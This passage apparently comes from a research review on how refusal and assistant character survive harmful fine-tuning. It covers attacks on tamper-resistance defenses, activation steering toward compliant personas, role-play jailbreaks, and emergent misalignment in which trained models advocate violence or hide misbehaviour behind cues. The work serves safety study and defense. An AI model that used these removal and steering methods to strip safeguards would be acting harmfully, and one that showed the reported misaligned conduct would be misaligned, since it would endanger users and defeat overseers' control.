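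The most revealing attacks used data with no restricted content. Qi and colleagues reason that if a model has truly lost some information, training on unrelated data can't bring it back. Yet TAR's accuracy on biosecurity largely recovered after training on the dataset its developers had used to represent knowledge the model should keep. RepNoise largely lost its protection after training on 100 benign examples, either everyday instructions or conversations about an obedient identity. The harmful information must therefore have remained in both networks. Łucki and colleagues found something similar for other unlearning methods at about the same time.

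The first released TAR model answered more than 45 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly without any retraining when Qi and colleagues used its normal chat format and read its full answers. On the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, its accuracy had been near the level of guessing.

### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed several of these findings in their revised paper and traced them to two errors. First, the ordinary data they had used to preserve the model's abilities contained a lot of restricted material, which explained why the chat format recovered so much knowledge. The weakness disappeared when they trained new models on cleaned data. Second, the software that shuffled training data had ignored their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders the model had already been trained on during its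 defensive training.

With the second error corrected, TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run, as Qi and colleagues had found, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that it was consistent for 500 steps. The first version of their paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, while the revised version claims hundreds. The narrower claim reduces the disagreement, since the new attacks on TAR all lasted 1,000 steps, but it doesn't answer the objection about unrelated data. The corrected model also had new problems. It reacted badly to harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

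### A search for the worst case

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier SafeTuneBed project to test tamper resistance systematically. It tests 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tune the model on benign data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters its internal representations while it runs.

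For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those where the model lost no more than 10 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but have become useless. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59.

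Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74, and for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

The released TAR model lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, more than any other published defense. But before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this gap arose because TAR often failed to answer with a letter as instructed, and a more lenient grader gave it 0.24. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less capable model can score lower without refusing more often. TAR's improvement may therefore reflect lost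 ability as much as surviving refusal.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to Llama-3-8B and two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using each defense's original settings. On the instruction-tuned models, Booster's average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average. T-Vaccine, the version of Vaccine that perturbs selected layers, still averaged at least 0.70 on the Llama models and reduced their MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1. These models often copied example answers from the prompt or refused harmless questions. T-Vaccine's developers had measured ability only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, which would have hidden this damage.

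Most of these defenses were designed for milder attacks, so the researchers also tested Booster and a version of TAR against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2 percent harmful data. They tuned each defense against this attack, then searched again for the attack settings that worked best against the defended model. Tuned Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. The TAR version lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82.

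Booster's protection also wore off with longer training in its original tests. Booster could still help a provider worried about a few harmful examples in a customer's upload.

The benchmark also lets readers compare attacked models with and without safety training, which most defense studies don't. The results suggest that assistant training doesn't reliably make a model harder to turn harmful than its base model. In the Qwen3 family, instruction-tuned models ended up somewhat less harmful than their base models after the same attacks, but deep resistance should have produced a much larger difference. Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models usually ended up more harmful. They refused about as often as the attacked base models but gave better answers to harmful requests.

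### Missing ability and lost disposition

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data gives the model less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Deep Ignorance* to build tamper resistance into open models, which they tested with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Defenses applied after pretraining have a much poorer record. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in independent tests the best methods resist several hundred.

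This contrast suggests that retraining removes a disposition to refuse more easily than it supplies a missing ability. This makes sense because refusing or complying is a choice between behaviors the model can already produce, so a few examples are enough to reverse it. Missing facts, however, have to come from the attacker's data, and an expert subject contains many of them. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Jain and colleagues that supports the point about refusal. They found that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a capability, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behavior.

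TAR and RepNoise both aimed to remove information, but the recovery after training on unrelated data indicates that they mainly made it harder to use. In effect, they gave the models another disposition, which faded as dispositions usually do, so their failures are not counterexamples.

The comparison isn't controlled, because step counts from different studies involve different models, datasets and definitions of success. TamperBench doesn't provide a controlled comparison either, since Hossain and colleagues limited it to defenses based on refusal. A fair test would start with two versions of a model, one that never learned a subject and one that learned it but refuses to discuss it, and measure how much of the same training each needs to reach the same quality of answers.

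For most kinds of harm, keeping a model ignorant also can't replace training it to refuse. A model can write a harassing message or a fraudulent email without specialized knowledge, and a developer can't filter out general writing ability without ruining the model. Even when a harmful task does require specialized knowledge, a user could supply it in the prompt.

The distinction between ability and disposition does not help decide between the two accounts of safety behavior, because a localized refusal mechanism and an assistant character are both dispositions that select among things the network can do. Either could fade quickly under retraining while the abilities remained.

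### Measuring the cost of removal

An attacker with enough data and computation can retrain any behavior. In one control, Rosati and colleagues trained a network with random weights, which had never learned any language, on 10,000 harmful examples. Its harmfulness rating reached 0.82 to 0.86, higher than that of the attacked Llama chat model, because it had learned to imitate the text in the dataset. A safeguard's eventual failure therefore doesn't show where safety behavior resides, since safety would eventually fail wherever it was.

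The cost of removing it is more informative. Qi and colleagues mention a rating for safes that certifies resistance to an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Rosati and colleagues propose something similar for models. They define resistance as the smallest number of training steps an attacker needs to push the model past a chosen level of harm, and they also require that the model learn harmless tasks about as efficiently as before. The two conditions can be combined into a ratio:

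selectivity = (H_defended / H_undefended) / (B_defended / B_undefended)

Here H is the number of steps needed to make the model harmful, and B is the number needed to teach it a benign task to a fixed standard. If a defense makes both harmful and benign training ten times as long, the ratio is 1, and the defense has only made the model harder to train. A large ratio would mean the resistance is specific to harmful training.

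The existing evidence covers parts of this ratio. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity TAR model on economics texts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent on economics questions but only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent on biosecurity, so the model could still learn something harmless. However, they did not report how quickly an undefended model would have learned the same material. They also used a tenth of the learning rate of a typical attack, which may have avoided the instability that Qi and colleagues found.

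*TamperTest*, another testing framework, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, instead of only before and after, and summarizes the result in a single number called the tamper resistance integral. This comes closer to measuring how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, because it can distinguish one that fails at once from one that fails slowly.

Even the better results look more modest in dollar terms. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* probably cost about $200, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The models were small, and the writer knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

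None of these tamper-resistance studies compared refusal with other trained behaviors in the same model, which would be the most useful measurement for finding where safety behavior sits. An experimenter could remove refusal, a formatting habit, and a tendency to admit uncertainty, each with data that teaches the opposite, and count the training steps each removal takes. If refusal is a thin change like any other, removing it should take about as many steps as removing a formatting habit learned from a similar amount of data. If refusal is instead part of the model's character, removing it should also weaken the tendency to admit uncertainty, even though the data used to remove refusal never touched on uncertainty.

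## Does refusal depend on a wider assistant character?

The character account predicts that changing a model's persona will also change refusal. Zhong and Li tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning. They pushed the models' activations toward a compliant persona and then tried to restore refusal.

### Pushing a model toward a compliant persona

Zhong and Li built the persona direction from a difference of averages, much as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction. Eight system instructions told the model to be an open, factual expert, and eight told it to be evasive. The model answered 15 questions under each instruction, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token before each reply. They subtracted the evasive average from the open one to get a vector v. They then added a multiple of v to the activations at layer 20 and gave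 each model the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT.

They tried to restore refusal in two ways. First, they added the refusal direction, either at layer 14, before the persona push, or at layers 22 and 24, after it. Second, they removed the persona direction at a single layer. The table shows percentages of replies. A reply counts as "harmful" if it contained no refusal phrase and at least one of two classifiers judged it harmful.

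| Intervention | Llama, refused | Llama, harmful | Qwen, refused | Qwen, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 69.0 | 5.1 |
| Persona push at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
| Push, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Push, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 69.6 | 16.9 |
| Push, refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 70.0 | 18.5 |
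| Push, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 |
| Push, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 75.7 | 12.8 |
| Push, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 38.3 | 27.8 |
| Push, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 32.3 | 30.4 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the pushed models still compute a refusal signal, and that the persona determines in the late layers whether this signal leads to refusal. Refusal could then depend on both a compact signal and the assistant's wider character. The product r = ab from the two-weight example also applies here if a is the strength of the refusal signal and b is how strongly that signal affects the response under the current persona. Removing the refusal direction sets a to zero, and a strong push toward compliance sets b to zero. Either change eliminates refusal, so an experimenter who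 varies only a will find that a single direction controls it. Lee and colleagues' results with frozen models are also consistent with this explanation, since training the upper layers removed refusal while the lower layers stayed the same.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, however. The most impressive recovery came from removing the persona direction at the layer where the researchers had just added it. If P stands for the removal and α for the strength of the push,

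P(x + αv) = Px

because P deletes everything along v. The push vanishes completely, so a recovery to nearly the original refusal rate is unsurprising. Removal at layer 18 failed for an equally simple reason, which is that it came before the push. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Two layers after the push, most of its effect on refusal still depended on the persona direction.

The layer-20 result also suggests that refusal doesn't need any contribution from the persona direction at that layer, though Zhong and Li don't discuss this. Px is an ordinary model's state at layer 20 with its component along v removed, and in this state Llama refused about as often as the unmodified model. A strong push can block refusal, but this doesn't show that refusal normally relies on the persona.

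The comparison between early and late layers also has a problem. When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction at layer 14, one classifier judged 98.1 percent of Llama's replies unsafe, yet the replies averaged only 0.01 for leaked harmful information on a scale from 0 to 3. The replies apparently contained almost nothing harmful, so the early addition may have disrupted the model's output in another way. Combining it with removal at layer 22, which had been a successful repair on its own, lowered Llama's refusal rate from 85.9 to 31.9 percent. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition can cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removal experiments.

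It is also debatable whether v represents a persona. Several of the evasive instructions told the model to refuse, so v partly captures the difference between answering and refusing. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li consider these values too small for the push simply to cancel refusal. But they are more than ten times what chance would produce, and a long enough vector can have a large component opposite the refusal direction even at a small cosine.

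The random control is inconclusive because removing one random direction out of several thousand barely changes the push. A better control would have added an equally long vector for some unrelated trait. Both models stayed coherent on 50 harmless prompts with the push applied, so it hadn't broken them completely.

The study is a workshop paper, and both models it tested date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Zhong and Li caution that larger models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may behave differently. They did no fine-tuning, so it is also unclear whether harmful fine-tuning removes refusal in the same way.

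### The persona of the user

Refusal also depends on who seems to be asking. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to look less suspicious, and it answered 39 percent of them. They then built steering vectors for user attributes such as altruism and selfishness. Subtracting the selfishness vector at layer 13 of 40 raised the share to 52 percent, while steering directly against refusal raised it only to about 42 percent.

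The second comparison is weak evidence about which mechanism matters more. Arditi and colleagues almost eliminated refusal by removing a direction at every layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied their refusal vector at one layer and derived it from yes-or-no questions about willingness to respond, so it may have been a poor vector. The two methods in the comparison also differed by only ten replies across 100 requests.

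To explain the effect, the researchers transferred activations from the steered model into a new prompt that asked about the user's motives. The model described those motives more charitably when the user seemed unselfish. For example, it interpreted a request for misinformation as an exercise in critical thinking. If this explanation is right, the user's persona changes how the model interprets the request, and the assistant's own character can stay the same.

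*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* extends this work by dividing user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. Each occupies its own small set of directions, and a prompt's position along them predicts whether the model will refuse. Refusal is therefore sensitive to context as well as the content of a request, but this doesn't show that it depends on the assistant's character.

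### Narrow training that changes many traits

Evidence about the assistant's own character comes mostly from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow training on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

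*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers graded replies to 44 varied questions for malicious intent and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any one of these domains made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

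The comparison with correct advice is evidence against the idea that any further training wears away a thin layer of good behavior. Domingues and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and, for twelve of the datasets, also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Misalignment was close to zero in the models trained on good answers.

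A more specific version of the erosion idea is still possible. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that bad data undoes alignment and returns the model to the tendencies of its base model. As evidence, it reports that the base and misaligned Qwen models both assigned a harmful answer a much higher probability than the aligned model did. But this comparison uses only one question-and-answer pair, and a model playing a villainous character would also assign that answer a high probability.

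*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) favors a change of character as the explanation, because the changes it describes were coherent, carried over to new contexts and left general abilities intact. These findings are evidence against simple damage, but they don't show that the traits change together. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviors had changed. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Narrow training can therefore change many traits, but by different amounts, whereas a single good-to-bad scale would require them all to change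 by the same amount.

### Measuring character inside the model

Wang and colleagues studied what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. They trained one with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after training on bad data. They then steered the model along the 1,000 best candidates and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

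The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the model showed no misalignment on the test questions at that level, so a model can start to change internally before its measured behavior does.

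Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering along individual features made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62 percent of the time and returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates of misalignment. Bad data strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas and weakened features related both to safety and to the assistant's identity, which fits the character account.

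The persona vector method starts from a named trait instead of searching for whatever has changed. In 2025, Chen and colleagues averaged activations under contrasting instructions to find directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, then steered models along them. They found that later training can move a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. Zhong and Li used the method for eight other traits in four opposing pairs, such as hostile and patient. Steering toward antisocial traits made replies more hostile, and steering toward kind traits made them more emotionally attentive. The two directions in each pair had roughly opposite effects.

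Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured something broader, which is how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. (They are a different group from the one behind *Safety Anchor*.) They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's replies. The assistant axis is

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean over the other roles)

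This direction nearly matched the one along which the roles differed most. Steering the Gemma and Llama base models along it made them describe themselves more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. Like the refusal direction, this direction seems to build on something the model learned in pretraining.

Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply. These drew harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 5 percent for the same questions without the role-play. Steering toward the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced harmful replies but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Most often, the steered models gave harmless answers. For example, when the prompt cast Llama as an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses,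 the steered model suggested boycotts instead of sabotage. A test that counts only refusals would therefore have missed most of the safety gained by strengthening the assistant character.

A gentler intervention acts only when the model drifts. At several late layers, it changes the activation h to

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length one and τ is a typical value for the assistant. If h · v is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3 along the axis, and if h · v is already above 5, it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama this cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

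Distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play many roles and, in each one, answer an unrelated question and then a harmful one. Its position on the axis in the first reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies to the second question (r = 0.39 to 0.52 across their tests), so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful replies.

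In Zhong and Li's two models, the assistant axis was nearly perpendicular to both the refusal direction (cosines of −0.12 and −0.06) and the compliant persona. Whatever blocked refusal in their experiment was therefore not a general departure from the assistant's character.

### Broad effects from compact mechanisms

It would be easy to conclude from all this that safety behavior is spread throughout the network. But if a single direction can produce a shift in character or reverse it, the mechanism that controls the shift is itself compact. Suppose that the model's tendency toward trait j is wⱼ · x, where x is the activation and wⱼ is the direction that later layers read for that trait. Adding αv changes the tendency by

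α (wⱼ · v)

Changing α then shifts every trait whose wⱼ overlaps with v, and subtracting the same vector shifts them all back. So you can't tell from the number of traits that change how many directions or weights it takes to change them.

Several findings indicate that emergent misalignment depends on a small part of the network. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced it with a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix, the smallest update that LoRA allows. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that deleting a sparse set of weights, identified from one kind of bad data, often reduced the broad misalignment caused by later training on another kind. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three misaligned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that three of the five attention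 heads that contributed most were the same in each. The persona direction also matters during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing it throughout a LoRA run lowered broad misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4 percent.

A compact representation can still involve several directions, though. Wang and colleagues needed ten features, which had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature's effects matched any misaligned model's pattern of behavior. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70 percent of the variation among roles.

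Controlling a character with a single direction does not mean that the character is stored in one place. The direction can select a villain without containing everything the model has learned about how villains talk, which is probably spread across much of the network.

The persona directions complicate the choice between a localized refusal mechanism and a distributed assistant character. They are small, as we would expect of a localized mechanism, but they affect many traits, as we would expect of a distributed character. A defender who found such a direction would have something specific to monitor, but losing control of it would change much more than refusal.

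### Worse personas, or a bad persona more often

If bad training data works through personas, it could make every persona worse, or it could leave the personas alone and bring out a bad one more often. A forum post from 2026 calls the first possibility persona corruption and the second role miscasting. The distinction follows from a rule of probability:

P(harmful reply) = Σ P(persona) · P(harmful reply | persona)

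Suppose a model normally acts as the assistant 99 percent of the time and as a villain 1 percent of the time. If the assistant gives harmful replies 1 percent of the time and the villain 80 percent, about 2 percent of all replies are harmful. If the villain's share rises to 25 percent, the overall rate rises to about 21 percent. The rate would be about the same if the villain's share stayed at 1 percent but the assistant gave harmful replies 20 percent of the time. These two cases call for different remedies, but a single misalignment score would be about the same for both.

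The post compares persona vectors in models from several families before and after narrow fine-tuning, using 48 to 200 roles per family. Most of the change was a single shift that moved all the roles in a similar direction, which the post interprets as a sign of corruption. However, a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned also showed such a shift, so the shift may result from narrow fine-tuning in general. The assistant often moved further than the other roles, and within each family, the models in which it moved furthest were the most misaligned. The post interprets this as a sign of miscasting.

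They conclude that both processes probably occur and call the evidence suggestive. Each family included only three to five misaligned models, and only the Qwen family had enough for a significance test. Steering against the shared shift reduced misalignment in Qwen but not in Llama. The researchers also had to instruct the model to play a role in order to measure it, which may have changed the behavior they wanted to measure. The post hasn't been peer reviewed, and its most useful contribution so far is the distinction between the two processes.

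### Losing refusal without losing the character

The character account would be in doubt if a model could lose refusal while keeping its other traits, or lose those traits and still refuse. Both seem to happen. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak because a misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harm. It may praise tyranny in an open-ended conversation but decline to help with a crime.

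Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that never went through refusal training. Its developers had removed refusals from the training examples and rewarded the model for answering every request. It scored 7 percent on the misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems but was not broadly misaligned. Training on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. Because this model had no refusal training, emergent misalignment can't consist only of losing that training.

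The separation wasn't perfect. One of the narrow problems was that the model suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't asked about it. Wang and colleagues think this was probably an unintended result of training it to comply with everything. Some concern for the user may have disappeared along with refusal, as the character account would predict. A defender of that account could also argue that the model had a coherent character of its own, a well-meaning assistant that never refuses.

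*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of removing refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: supervised training on harmful replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful compliance, and direct removal of the refusal direction from the weights. All three produced models that complied with nearly every harmful request, but the side effects differed. Supervised training caused the largest changes on personality questionnaires and on tests of truthfulness and ethics. It also made the models much worse at judging whether a request violated safety policy. The models trained with reinforcement learning judged this about as well as the originals, while complying with the same requests.

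So whether other traits change seems to depend on how refusal is lost. Supervised training on harmful replies, the attack most of the defenses face, had the widest effects here. Some of those effects may reflect general damage more than a new character, because Llama's score on difficult science questions also fell from 51.8 to 32.5 percent.

Asking the models to reflect on safety before answering gave mixed results. On a scale from 1 to 5, it lowered the harmfulness of the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0, but the supervised Qwen model only dropped from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj take this to mean that supervised training destroys the awareness that reflection relies on. Their Llama results don't support that, because reflection helped both models about as much. The supervised model dropped from 4.9 to 2.5, and the one trained with reinforcement learning dropped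 from 5.0 to 2.7.

None of these models had emergent misalignment, so a direct comparison would require training one copy of a model on harmful compliance and another on an equal amount of bad advice, then measuring refusal and other traits in both. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark could be used for most of this because it tracks refusal separately and includes matched controls. For four of its eight behaviors, a refusal counts as a good outcome, so a model that lost only refusal would score worse on them. The other four (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination) would show whether anything else had changed.

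## Do defenses built for refusal also protect the wider character?

If refusal is one expression of a broader assistant character, a defense that preserves refusal by preserving that character should also limit emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested four general-purpose defenses against emergent misalignment. Two greatly reduced it, but later studies indicate that such reductions can depend on the wording of the test questions.

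### Four defenses against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,400 subtly bad answers in one of four subjects: insecure code, or harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the model 24 general questions and 30 unseen questions from the training subject. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies, and coherent replies with low alignment scores counted as misaligned. An ideal defense would eliminate misaligned replies to the general questions but leave their rate unchanged on questions from the training subject, because the narrow behavior stands in for a task a customer wants the model to learn.

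Like the penalty in Goel and colleagues' adaptive method, the KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original aligned model, but its strength stays fixed. The feature penalty limits the squared distance between the two models' hidden states at every fifth layer. Interleaving adds ordinary questions with good answers to the customer's data, in an amount equal to 5 percent of that data. It resembles Lisa's replay of safety data, except that the questions are harmless and nothing limits how far the weights move. Safe LoRA, the fourth defense, projects the weight update after fine-tuning ends.

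Each cell of the table shows two percentages of misaligned replies, first to general questions and then to questions within the training subject.

| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0, 51.6 | 25.3, 22.7 | 19.8, 51.7 | 26.3, 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4, 25.7 | 2.2, 8.7 | 1.6, 35.8 | 2.0, 6.6 |
| Feature penalty | 3.6, 53.0 | 26.8, 22.0 | 20.2, 51.3 | 24.4, 17.7 |
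| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.3 | 2.2, 33.7 | 19.7, 9.6 | 5.8, 33.1 | 15.6, 5.6 |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 0.5, 22.3 | 2.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 3.5 | 2.6, 4.1 |
| Interleaving | 0.6, 51.7 | 2.3, 21.2 | 4.4, 52.0 | 1.4, 17.2 |

On average, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 91.5 percent, and interleaving reduced it by 87.1 percent. Both did about as well on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only interleaving let the model learn the narrow behavior in full, while the KL penalty prevented about half of it.

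Kaczér and colleagues conclude that Safe LoRA helps only slightly, but its effect depends on the threshold. At 0.5, it removed about 90 percent of the broad misalignment, but also nearly everything the model had learned from the legal and medical data. At 0.3, it removed more of the narrow behavior than of the broad misalignment in two subjects. Safe LoRA builds its projection from everything that assistant training changed, so if the assistant's character had its own directions in the weights, the projection should have protected that character selectively. Instead, it seems to have mostly shrunk the fine-tuning update.

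The feature penalty's failure is less informative. None of the strengths from 0.01 to 1.0 noticeably reduced the narrow behavior either, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrict the model at all.

The KL penalty interfered with learning some harmless tasks much more than others. One task was arithmetic with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three swapped versions, and the other defenses did nearly as well, but the model with the KL penalty never exceeded 1 percent. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, it scored 44.6 percent, compared with 41.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty seems to block tasks that contradict the model's existing behavior more than tasks that are merely unfamiliar. Its protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Turner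 and colleagues in which a narrowly misaligned model, trained with a KL penalty, became broadly misaligned after a little further training without it.

Interleaving made incoherent replies more common. After security training, 26 percent of replies to general questions were incoherent, compared with 19 percent without interleaving. Raising the share of ordinary data to 20 percent increased the rate of incoherent replies to 32 percent.

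In a later version of their study, Kaczér and colleagues used already misaligned models to choose which ordinary examples to interleave, then repeated the selection with refusals filtered out. Filtering out refusals lowered broad misalignment in the three advice subjects from 2.4–3.4 percent to 0.8–1.5 percent on the smaller Qwen model, and from 13.8–16.7 percent to 4.0–7.9 percent on the larger one. Each figure comes from a single run. Misaligned models probably assign refusals low probability, so the original selection may have included too many of them and too few helpful answers. Even so, the result suggests that a defender can protect the wider character without showing the model any refusals, and that examples of ordinary helpfulness matter more.

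### Misalignment that ordinary data hides

Interleaving could work by preserving the assistant's character everywhere, or by teaching the model to confine its bad behavior to one kind of request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for the second explanation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, less than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's replies to standard test questions were misaligned, and less than 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's.

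The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples. With only 20 percent insecure code in the training data, 22.3 percent of GPT-4o's replies and 31.2 percent of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. Training on 90 percent insecure code raised these figures to 25.0 and 43.3 percent.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained both fish and a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned replies to the standard questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its replies were misaligned. It was as accurate as the original model on a test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

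Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning left the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, then tried to repair them by training on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

These results make Kaczér and colleagues' success with interleaving harder to interpret, because their general questions contained no such cues. Interleaving may still be worthwhile, because the interventions Dubiński and colleagues studied also lowered the rate of misalignment when cues were present. This means the ordinary data did more than hide the misalignment.

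### Asking for the bad trait during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then omits it when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

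This works because training changes a model only as far as its current replies differ from the target. Let T be how strongly the training replies show a trait, and s how strongly the model already shows it when given the instruction. Training then has to supply only the difference. If a fraction k of what the model learns carries over to prompts without the instruction,

change in ordinary use ≈ k (T − s)

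Suppose T is 80 and k is one-half. Without an instruction, s might be 0, and training would raise the trait by 40 in ordinary use. With an instruction that raises s to 70, training would raise the trait by only 5. If s exceeded T, training would reduce the trait.

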